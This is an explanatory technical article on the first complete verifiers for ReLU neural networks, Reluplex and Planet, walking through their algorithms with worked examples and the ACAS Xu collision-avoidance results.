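# Reluplex, Planet, AI2 and ERAN: the first ReLU network verifiers and their limits on network size

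## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what was possible before 2017?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. The set might contain all positions and speeds of an approaching aircraft within certain limits, or all slightly altered copies of a photograph. The property might be that the network never produces a particular dangerous output.

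Before 2017, verifiers that covered every point in a continuous set of inputs had handled a few dozen neurons at most. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) and *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented the tools Reluplex and Planet, which handled much larger networks. Gehr and colleagues followed with AI2 in 2018. ERAN is a later collection of analyses, the earliest of which, DeepZ, comes from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018).

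### Networks and specifications

A neural network computes in layers. The input layer holds the network's input, such as sensor readings or pixel brightness values. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies the previous layer's values by numbers called weights, adds the products and another number called its bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification begins once they no longer change.

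The activation function that matters most here is the ReLU, max(0, x), which passes a positive value unchanged and turns a negative value into 0. Let Vᵢ be the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the matrix of weights leading into that layer, and Bᵢ the list of its biases. Katz and colleagues then define a ReLU network by the equation

Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Repeating the calculation from the input layer onwards gives the output. Designers often leave the ReLU off the last layer, so that outputs can be negative.

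A specification states the property to be proved as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. For these tools the constraints are linear, meaning that each requires a weighted sum of inputs and outputs to be at least, at most or equal to some constant. Ehlers defines the verification problem as finding an input x and output y that satisfy a set of linear constraints and for which y = f(x), where f is the function the network computes, or concluding that none exist. To prove a property, the user writes constraints that describe a violation of it. Any solution is then a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

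One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five inputs and give a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score wins. The property covers an intruder almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
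- The intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own is at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly opposite.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The verifier searches for a violation, which is an input in this region where the score of "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. This adds four linear inequalities to the ones above.

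Such a specification is very hard to write for handwriting. Ehlers remarks that people leave this task to machine learning because it is very hard to formalise what separates a 2 from a 7 in all common styles. Researchers have instead mostly verified local robustness, the property that every input within a given distance of one chosen input receives the same label. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, which means that no coordinate differs by more than δ. For an image, this condition is two linear inequalities per pixel, since each pixel of x′ must be at least its original value minus δ and at most its original value plus δ.

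Ehlers tried a version of this on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. He took an image of a 3, let every pixel except those near the border change by up to 8% of the intensity range, and asked whether the network would label any resulting image as a 4. Each such query rules out one wrong label, so proving full local robustness for ten digits takes nine queries, and the proof covers only one image and its neighbourhood. The aircraft property is stronger in this respect because it covers a whole region of situations that an engineer can describe in advance.

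### Why testing cannot settle the question

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. A finer grid soon requires too many tests. Testing 100 values for each of the five aircraft inputs takes 10 billion cases and still leaves gaps. For an image of 784 pixels, trying just two values per pixel takes 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

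Random sampling avoids the explosion, but it gives only a probabilistic guarantee, as Pulina and Tacchella pointed out in 2010 in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Testing is also less convincing because networks can't be relied on to behave similarly at neighbouring points. An adversary can often change a correctly classified image very slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Such inputs may be so rare that a random sample never contains one, yet easy to find by searching for them.

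### From phases to linear programs

Every ReLU has two phases. It is active when its input is positive, and its output then equals its input. It is inactive when its input is negative, and its output is then 0. An input of exactly 0 fits either phase. The ReLU is linear within each phase. Assuming that it is active means adding the constraints that its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. Assuming that it is inactive means adding the constraints that its input is at most 0 and its output is 0.

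Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the network is linear, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program. A linear programming solver determines whether any values satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and it can also find the solution that maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity. Some methods do this in polynomial time, so solving a single program takes little compute even for a fairly large network.

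A network with two ReLUs shows the whole procedure. It has one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose the property is that y stays below 1.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. A violation would need y ≥ 1.5. Two ReLUs with two phases each give four linear programs:

| h₁ | h₂ | Allowed x | Output y | Can y reach 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | only 0 | 0 | no |
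| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x | no, at most 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x | no, at most 1 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 | no |

None of the four programs has a solution, and together they cover every possible x, so the property is proved. If the limit were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the second program would have solutions, such as x = 0.7 with y = 0.7. That is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on 0.7.

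With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ programs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. That figure is the worst case. In the example, if x is known to lie between 0.2 and 1, then h₁ is always active and h₂ always inactive, so one program is enough. A ReLU is unstable if the computed bounds allow it to be active on some inputs in the set and inactive on others. Only unstable ReLUs need a case split, in which the verifier assumes first one phase and then the other. A smaller input set usually leaves fewer unstable ReLUs. Even so, Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

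Two kinds of general-purpose solver can organise such a search. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and backtracks when a partial choice leads to a contradiction. An SMT solver combines that search with a procedure for arithmetic, so its formulas can also contain inequalities between numbers. Since a ReLU is easy to write as "either active or inactive", an SMT solver can in principle verify any ReLU network. But Katz and colleagues found that the solvers had to work through so many combinations of phases that they were usable only for very small networks.

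### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Solving all 2ⁿ linear programs is sound and complete, at least when the arithmetic is exact.

This combination is impossible for ordinary software in general, because by Rice's theorem no tool can decide automatically, for every program, whether the program is correct (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). A ReLU network of the kind described here is much simpler. It has no loops and only finitely many combinations of phases, so a complete method exists, though it may take too long to run.

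Giving up completeness can save much of that time. In the two-ReLU network, a verifier could skip the case splits and track only the range of each value. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This calculation is sound because the true output is always inside the range. But it cannot prove the true claim that y stays below 1.5, because it does not account for h₁ and h₂ never being large at the same time. The verifier has to report that the result is inconclusive. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement for all formal methods, but say a tool may give up completeness for speed.

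### Verification before 2017

Pulina and Tacchella made the first serious attempt to verify a neural network in 2010. Their network predicted one coordinate of the position of an industrial robot's arm from the angles of its six joints. It had six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. Ehlers later gave the size of their networks as 6 neurons. The hidden neurons used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of the ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella covered this curve with a row of boxes and passed the simplified network to a solver called HySAT. If HySAT found a violation that did not occur in the real network, they made the boxes narrower and tried again.

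They wanted to prove that the predicted position always stays within 0.35 metres of the centre, as it did in all 141 training examples. The tightest range they could prove was 0.575 metres, and at 0.55 metres there were real counterexamples. The network's average error in ordinary validation was only 0.024 metres, but for one set of joint angles found during verification, it predicted 0.484 metres where a simulator gave 0.17. After retraining the network on inputs found this way, they could prove a range of 0.45 metres.

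Even for a network with three hidden neurons, checking took much longer as the boxes got narrower. HySAT checked one easy property in 0.13 seconds with boxes of width 0.5, in 30 seconds with width 0.05, and in about 27 hours with width 0.005. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) later compared SMT solvers on somewhat larger networks, but these had at most 20 hidden neurons.

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried to verify a neural network controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Ehlers puts its size at 26 neurons. They had to model the physics as well as the network, in steps of 20 milliseconds. With a direct translation into the language of their SMT solver, iSAT3, a simple property took 11 minutes to check over three steps and exceeded the 15-minute limit at four. Special routines for the network and the cart extended the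 check to 500 steps, or ten seconds of motion. Scheibler and colleagues still concluded that only "very basic safety properties" could be verified. Part of the difficulty came from the equations of motion, so the results don't show how hard the network alone was to verify.

Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, called the robot-arm paper's network tiny. Even a beginner's tutorial at the time built a digit classifier with tens or hundreds of neurons in each hidden layer. Kuper also wondered what safety could mean for a classifier, whose output has no safe range, and suggested that some notion of "local safety" around known examples might be a good place to start.

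In 2016, Bastani and colleagues searched for misclassified inputs near a given image by fixing every ReLU in the phase it has on that image. This needs only one linear program, but it leaves out every part of the neighbourhood where some ReLU is in a different phase.

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2017, first released in 2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues replaced the infinite neighbourhood of an image with a finite set of points and checked layer by layer that all of them receive the same label. They could apply this method to much larger image classifiers. Katz and colleagues objected that the result holds only if the chosen points represent the whole neighbourhood, since a misclassified input might lie between them.

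## How does Reluplex work, and what did it prove about aircraft collision avoidance?

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear programs, to handle ReLUs. It starts with the linear part of the problem, temporarily allowing ReLU outputs that don't match their inputs, and then repairs any mismatches that remain. General-purpose SMT solvers instead work through combinations of phases, in which each ReLU is either active or inactive. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) called Reluplex's treatment of the ReLUs lazy and named it as the main reason the tool could handle larger networks.

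### The simplex method

The simplex method looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations while every variable stays between a lower and an upper bound. An inequality such as 2p + q ≤ 5 becomes the equation s = 2p + q, where s is a new variable with an upper bound of 5.

The equations form a table called the tableau. Each row gives one variable, called a basic variable, as a weighted sum of non-basic variables. At the start every variable has the value 0. This satisfies all the equations, since they contain no constants, but some variables may lie outside their bounds. The method then repeats two operations:

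- An update changes the value of one non-basic variable by some amount δ. Every basic variable whose row contains it changes as well, by δ times the weight in that row, so the equations stay true.
- A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic variable from its row. In the row s = 2p + q, swapping s and p gives p = s/2 − q/2, and this expression then replaces p in all the other rows. No value changes, and the new equations have exactly the same solutions as the old ones.

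If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the method can fix it with an update. A basic variable can't be changed directly because the other variables in its row determine its value, so the method first pivots it with a non-basic variable that has room to move in the right direction, and then updates it. An update may push other variables out of bounds, and the method then has to correct those too.

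The search can end in two ways. If every variable is within its bounds, the current values are a solution. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its row can move in the direction that would bring it back, there is no solution. For example, suppose p = q + r, where q and r can be at most 1 and p must be at least 3. Once q and r have both reached 1, p is only 2 and nothing can raise it. With a suitable rule for choosing which variables to swap, the search always ends in one of these two ways.

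### Repairing and splitting ReLUs

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables. The variable b is the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU, and f, which has a lower bound of 0, is the output that the next layer receives. The tableau's equations link b to the previous layer and f to the next, but none links b to f. Reluplex keeps the rule f = max(0, b) in a separate list of variable pairs, and the values of b and f may violate this rule during the search.

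The search first uses ordinary simplex steps to bring every variable within its bounds. If that is impossible, there is no counterexample, because the problem has no solution even without its ReLU rules. Otherwise, Reluplex checks whether each pair obeys the ReLU rule. If they all do, the current values describe a real run of the network and are therefore a counterexample. If a pair breaks the rule, Reluplex repairs it by changing f to max(0, b) or by changing b to f. If the variable to be changed is basic, Reluplex pivots first. If the repair pushes a variable out of bounds, the simplex steps resume.

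Repairs alone might go on forever, as Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs and pivots for each pair and makes a case split when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The aim is to split only the few ReLUs that keep needing repair. In the worst case Reluplex splits all of them, and each branch is then an ordinary linear program, so the search always finishes.

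### A worked example

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on the small network from the previous section, with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and y = h₁ + h₂. They ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. Each ReLU becomes a pair, (b₁, f₁) and (b₂, f₂). Three extra variables hold the network's equations:

a₁ = −x + b₁

a₂ = x + b₂

a₃ = −f₁ − f₂ + y

All three must equal 0, so their lower and upper bounds are both 0. They are the basic variables at the start. The search then takes five steps:

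1. The output y is 0 but must be at least 0.5. It is non-basic, so an update sets it to 0.5. This also raises a₃ to 0.5.
2. Now a₃ is too large. Reluplex pivots it with f₁ and sets it back to 0, which raises f₁ to 0.5. Every variable is within its bounds, but the first ReLU is broken, because f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is 0.
3. Reluplex repairs the pair by setting b₁ to 0.5. Both ReLUs are now correct, but a₁ has risen to 0.5.
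4. Reluplex pivots a₁ with x and sets a₁ back to 0. This raises x to 0.5, and a₂ rises to 0.5 with it.
5. Reluplex pivots a₂ with b₂ and sets a₂ back to 0, which lowers b₂ to −0.5.

Every variable starts at 0. The table lists the variables that have a different value after each step.

| After step | Equal to 0.5 | Equal to −0.5 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y, a₃ | – | a₃ is not 0 |
| 2 | f₁, y | – | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
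| 3 | b₁, f₁, y, a₁ | – | a₁ is not 0 |
| 4 | x, b₁, f₁, y, a₂ | – | a₂ is not 0 |
| 5 | x, b₁, f₁, y | b₂ | nothing |

In the last row every variable is within its bounds, and both ReLUs are correct: max(0, 0.5) is 0.5 and max(0, −0.5) is 0. The answer is x = 0.5 with y = 0.5, and Reluplex has found it with three pivots and no case split. (The paper describes this network as always returning its input. It actually returns the absolute value of x, which is the same thing for x between 0 and 1.)

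### Tighter bounds

Finding a solution can only show that a property is false. To prove a property, Reluplex has to rule out every combination of phases, and most of the reduction in this work comes from tightening the variables' bounds. Each row of the tableau, xᵢ = Σ cⱼxⱼ, limits its basic variable xᵢ. The lower limit is the sum obtained by using the lower bound of each xⱼ with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of each xⱼ with a negative one. Swapping the lower and upper bounds gives the upper limit. If either limit is tighter than the current bound on xᵢ, it replaces that bound, and the new bound may then tighten others.

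These bounds can determine the phase of a ReLU without a split. The ReLU must be active if the lower bound of b or of f is above 0, and inactive if the upper bound of b is below 0. For a ReLU that is still unstable, Bunel and colleagues list the remaining constraints: f is at least 0, at least b, and at most the upper bound of b.

That is enough to prove the property from the previous section, that y stays below 1.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Since b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, both are at most 1, and so are f₁ and f₂. A violation needs y ≥ 1.5. Because f₁ = y − f₂, f₁ must be at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and by the same argument so must f₂. Both ReLUs are therefore active, which means x and −x are both at least 0.5, and that is impossible. This proof needs no splits, whereas checking every combination of phases took four linear programs.

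Tightening takes time, so many simplex programs use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues applied it to one variable after every pivot and to the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others. In an ACAS Xu network, that is about 30 splits instead of 300.

### Undoing several splits at once

When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the phases assumed so far contradict each other, and Reluplex has to go back and try another branch. The simplest method is to undo the latest split, but that split may not have contributed to the contradiction.

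Suppose Reluplex has made eight nested splits and then finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. Every combination of phases for splits six, seven and eight would fail for the same reason, so Reluplex undoes all three at once. This technique, called conflict analysis, is standard in SAT and SMT solvers.

Another shortcut speeds up the search for counterexamples. If b can fall only a tiny amount below 0, Reluplex can treat the ReLU as active and ignore the negative values. Any solution it finds is still a real one, but if it finds none, the original problem may still have a solution among the values it ignored.

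Katz and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete. For soundness, suppose a counterexample exists. A pivot doesn't change the set of solutions, and tightening removes only values that no solution can have. A split keeps the counterexample in at least one branch, since its value of b is either at least 0 or at most 0. Some branch therefore always contains the counterexample, so Reluplex can't reject every branch. Completeness requires only one strategy that always finishes, and splitting every ReLU before running the simplex method always does. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the actual program uses inexact arithmetic for speed.

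### The ACAS Xu networks

The Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new family of collision-avoidance systems. Its designers had first computed a score for each possible advisory in each of a very large number of situations and stored the scores in a lookup table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes this table and its replacement by neural networks. Julian and Kochenderfer also helped create Reluplex.

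Seven quantities describe a situation. Five of them, the distance, the two angles and the two speeds, later became the networks' inputs. The other two are the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated and the previous advisory. The table covered 120 million combinations and held 600 million numbers. Even after the designers had reduced it by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 GB, which was too large for existing certified avionics. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues considered anything below 120 MB small enough.

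A single neural network trained to imitate the table needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory. This was too slow because the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories. Only one has to run in any given situation, and this arrangement was slightly faster than the table.

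Julian and colleagues compared the final networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. On average, the networks performed about as well as the table. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The networks reversed the direction of an advisory slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table. No certified safety-critical avionics had used a neural network before, and they suggested Reluplex as a possible route to certification.

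The networks that Katz and colleagues checked were an early prototype. Each has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers, which gives about 13,000 weights and biases. The networks in the compression paper have 45 neurons in each hidden layer, or 270 in total, so they can't be exactly the same ones.

### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first tested whether ordinary solvers could answer queries about the networks. They chose two of the networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each asking whether a certain output could reach a certain value. The correct answer was yes in every case. They ran four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSAT), the linear programming solver Gurobi, and Reluplex, with a four-hour limit.

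| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Reluplex needed less than 10 seconds for all but one query. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and a lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. Its logs showed that it finished quickly whenever it could avoid case splits and timed out otherwise.

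The comparison has two weaknesses. Every query had a solution, so it measured how fast the solvers find an example, not how fast they prove that none exists, which is harder and is what matters for safety. The encoding may also have put Gurobi at a disadvantage. Katz and colleagues encoded each ReLU using variables that can only be 0 or 1 and a very large constant M, which switches off the constraints of whichever phase does not apply. Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding that replaces M with each neuron's computed bounds. Those bounds allow fewer false solutions, so Gurobi would probably have done better with them.

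### The ten properties

The main experiment checked ten properties that an engineer might want a collision-avoidance system to have. Some applied to most of the 45 networks and some to only one. Each time in the table is the total for all networks with the given result.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 394,517 s (4.6 days) |
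| 2. In the same situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | proved for 1 network | 463 s (8 minutes) |
| | false for 35 networks | 82,419 s (23 hours) |
| 3. If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 28,156 s (8 hours) |
| 4. The same, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft | proved for 42 networks | 12,475 s (3.5 hours) |
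| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 19,355 s (5.4 hours) |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 network | 180,288 s (50 hours) |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | timeout on 1 network | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | false for 1 network | 40,102 s (11 hours) |
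| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even after a previous "weak right" | proved for 1 network | 99,634 s (28 hours) |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" (on a different network from property 6) | proved for 1 network | 19,944 s (5.5 hours) |

This makes 171 property-network pairs. Reluplex proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The finished queries took about ten days of computing in total.

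Property 3, whose exact limits appear in the previous section, and property 4 cover narrow regions where the distance varies by only 300 feet and the intruder's direction by less than 7 degrees. Reluplex took an average of 11 minutes per network to check property 3 and 5 minutes to check property 4. Property 7 covers every direction, every heading and every distance up to 60,760 feet, with nearly the full range of speeds. Reluplex could not finish checking it even for one network. The size of the region was one reason, but Katz and colleagues also found that network difficult.

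Reluplex avoided almost all of the search. Property 1 took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of phases. The deepest chain of splits, averaged over the networks tested, was 47 for property 1 and at most 69 for any property. Most ReLUs never needed a split. Still, an average of 37,000 splits and more than two and a half hours is a lot for checking one property of one small network.

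Property 2, one of the two properties that turned out to be false, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The specification was too strict, and the team decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even if the intruder is far away.

For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already shown signs of this inconsistency, and the counterexample confirmed it. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network.

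Each proof concerns a single output of a single network, so it does not show that an aircraft following a series of advisories will stay safe. Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to check that following the advisories prevents collisions. The proofs also leave out steps that the complete system takes to choose an advisory. In the design that Julian and colleagues describe, the system combines scores for several possible positions to allow for sensor errors and adjusts them with further costs, rather than simply picking the network's best score.

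The ten properties later became a standard test for verifiers. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) soon reported a much faster tool, Neurify, which took 1.16 seconds on property 10, compared with 23,683 seconds for Reluplex. The 2025 verification competition included 186 pairs of these properties and networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each pair (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

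### Robustness

Katz and colleagues also tested one ACAS Xu network for local robustness, treating the lowest-scoring advisory as its label. They picked five arbitrary inputs and tried five perturbation bounds δ for each.

| Input | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robust, 57 s | robust, 609 s | not robust, 24 s | not robust, 239 s | not robust, 135 s |
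| 2 | robust, 5 s | robust, 57 s | robust, 285 s | robust, 1,167 s | robust, 5,880 s |
| 3 | robust, 1 s | robust, 53 s | robust, 99 s | robust, 436 s | robust, 863 s |
| 4 | robust, 7 s | robust, 656 s | not robust, 1,168 s | not robust, 977 s | not robust, 2 s |
| 5 | robust, 6 s | robust, 221 s | robust, 1,331 s | robust, 4,344 s | robust, 14,560 s |

Julian and colleagues rescaled each input to a range of length 1 for training. If δ refers to the same scale, then δ = 0.1 lets each input move by a tenth of its range in either direction, which is about 6,000 feet for the distance. This is much larger than the invisible changes that researchers usually test on images.

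The time needed for a proof rises steeply with δ. For input 5, Reluplex took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at δ = 0.1. A larger neighbourhood leaves more ReLUs unstable, and each of those may need a split. Finding a counterexample took from 2 seconds to almost 20 minutes.

A user can try different values of δ to narrow down the largest one for which the network is robust at a given input. For input 4, it lies between 0.025 and 0.05. But each local robustness check covers only one neighbourhood, and the user has to choose a sensible δ for each input, because an input close to the border between two advisories will fail even for a tiny change. That failure is not necessarily a fault, since the advisory has to change somewhere.

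Global robustness avoids both problems. It requires that for any two inputs in a large region that differ by at most δ, every output score differs by less than ε. To check this, Reluplex needs two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Tightening the bounds also fixes fewer of them because the region is large. Katz and colleagues reported that Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen, which excluded the ACAS Xu networks.

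As a compromise, they proposed fixing one of the two inputs and limiting how much the scores may change around it. This needs only one copy of the network, and it works near the border between two advisories because the label may change. They tested it on an ACAS Xu network at five inputs, with δ = 0.018 and three values of ε. The property held in 12 of the 15 queries. Most proofs took between 7 and 25 minutes on one machine, but one took 38,161 seconds (about 10.6 hours). Dividing the work among five machines reduced this to 9,145 seconds (about 2.5 hours).

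## How does Planet combine a SAT solver with a linear approximation?

Planet chooses phases from the start, whereas Reluplex puts off choosing them for as long as it can. Planet's SAT solver assigns a phase to one neuron after another, and a linear program checks whether each partial assignment is feasible. If it isn't, Planet can discard every combination of phases that includes that partial assignment.

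The test needs linear constraints for every neuron, including those that have no phase yet, but a ReLU is not linear. Ehlers therefore enclosed each undecided ReLU in a triangle.

### The triangle relaxation

Let c be the weighted sum that goes into a ReLU, d its output, and [l, u] the bounds on c, with l below 0 and u above 0. On a graph, the true pairs of c and d form a bent line. It runs flat along d = 0 from c = l to c = 0 and then rises along d = c until c = u. Ehlers replaced this line with three linear constraints:

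d ≥ 0

d ≥ c

d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The first two keep d on or above the bent line, and the third keeps it on or below the straight line joining the bent line's two ends. Together they form a relaxation, which contains every pair of values the ReLU can produce and some it cannot.

If l = −1 and u = 3, the third constraint becomes d ≤ 3(c + 1)/4. The triangle then has corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3) and an area of 1.5. The error is largest at c = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75. Reluplex uses the limit d ≤ u instead of the third constraint. This allows outputs up to 3 at c = 0 and gives a region with an area of 7.5, five times that of the triangle.

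The slanted side matters because it bounds a ReLU's output in terms of its input. In the two-ReLU network from the first section (h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂), tracking ranges could not prove that y stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. The triangles give h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum, so a single linear program proves the property. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) works through a similar network, for which Planet finishes before its SAT solver starts.

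The triangle is the tightest possible set of linear constraints on c and d for a single ReLU considered separately, although constraints that cover several ReLUs together can be tighter. Later researchers widely adopted the triangle. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls it the triangle relaxation, and *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) calls it the Planet relaxation.

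### Tightening the bounds

The area of the triangle is −lu/2, so tighter bounds make it smaller. If l rises from −1 to −0.2 in the example above, the area falls from 1.5 to 0.3. If l rises to 0 or more, the ReLU is always active and needs no triangle.

Planet gets its first bounds by passing ranges through the network layer by layer. It then builds one linear program for the whole network, with an equation for each weighted sum, a triangle for each unstable ReLU, and the constraints that describe a violation of the property. It solves this program twice for every neuron, to find the neuron's smallest and largest possible values. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which may tighten the bounds further in the next round.

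Because the program includes the violation as a constraint, the bounds only have to hold for inputs that could be counterexamples. Suppose the small network also outputs h₁, and a violation needs h₁ to be at least 0.6. Since h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, x must be at least 0.2. This makes the first ReLU active and the second inactive, so h₁ equals x, and the next round raises the lower bound on x to 0.6.

Planet stops updating the neurons' bounds when a round changes them by less than 1.0 in total. For very large networks, it also stops after 5,000 updates, provided it has updated each neuron's bounds at least three times.

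### Max-pooling

Image classifiers often contain max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs. Reluplex did not support them directly. Planet gives each of these neurons one phase per input, in which that input is the largest. Once Planet has fixed the phase, the neuron's output equals the corresponding input.

An undecided max-pooling neuron needs a relaxation too. If its inputs are c₁ to cₖ, with lower bounds l₁ to lₖ, Planet requires its output d to be at least as large as every input, and adds the upper limit

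d ≤ (c₁ − l₁) + … + (cₖ − lₖ) + max(l₁, …, lₖ)

Ehlers describes these as the tightest possible linear constraints, but that is true only if the inputs have no known upper bounds. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the constraint d ≤ c₁ + c₂ allows an output of 2 when both inputs are 1, although the output can never exceed 1.

It is also possible to build max-pooling out of ReLUs, as Bunel and colleagues did in order to run Reluplex on such networks. If l₂ is a lower bound on x₂, then

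max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − l₂) + l₂

The second ReLU is always active, so only the first may need a split. A max-pooling neuron with 16 inputs takes 15 of these pairwise steps, so 30 ReLUs replace it.

### The search

Planet combines Minisat, an existing SAT solver, with GLPK, a free linear programming solver. Minisat works with true-or-false variables, one for each phase of each neuron, and its initial clauses require every neuron to have exactly one phase. The search then repeats these steps:

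1. The SAT solver adds any phases that its clauses already force.
2. Planet passes the bounds through the network again and looks for more neurons whose phase is now certain. If it finds any, it returns to step 1.
3. A linear program tests the current choice. Neurons with a phase get their exact constraints, and the others keep their relaxation.
4. If the program has no solution, Planet adds a clause that forbids this choice, and the SAT solver backtracks.
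5. If the program has a solution and every neuron has a phase, the solution is a counterexample, because no relaxed neuron remains. If some neurons are still undecided, the SAT solver picks a phase for one of them.

When the clauses leave no possible combination of phases, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

Ehlers illustrates step 2 with a max-pooling neuron m that takes the larger of two ReLU outputs, r₁ and r₂. Suppose r₁ lies between 0 and 1.5, and r₂ between 0.1 and 2. If the SAT solver makes the first ReLU inactive, r₁ is 0, so m must equal r₂. Planet can also reason backwards from m, so if m must be at least 0.5 and r₁ is 0, then r₂ must be at least 0.5. One such pass takes time proportional to the size of the network, which is far less than solving a linear program takes.

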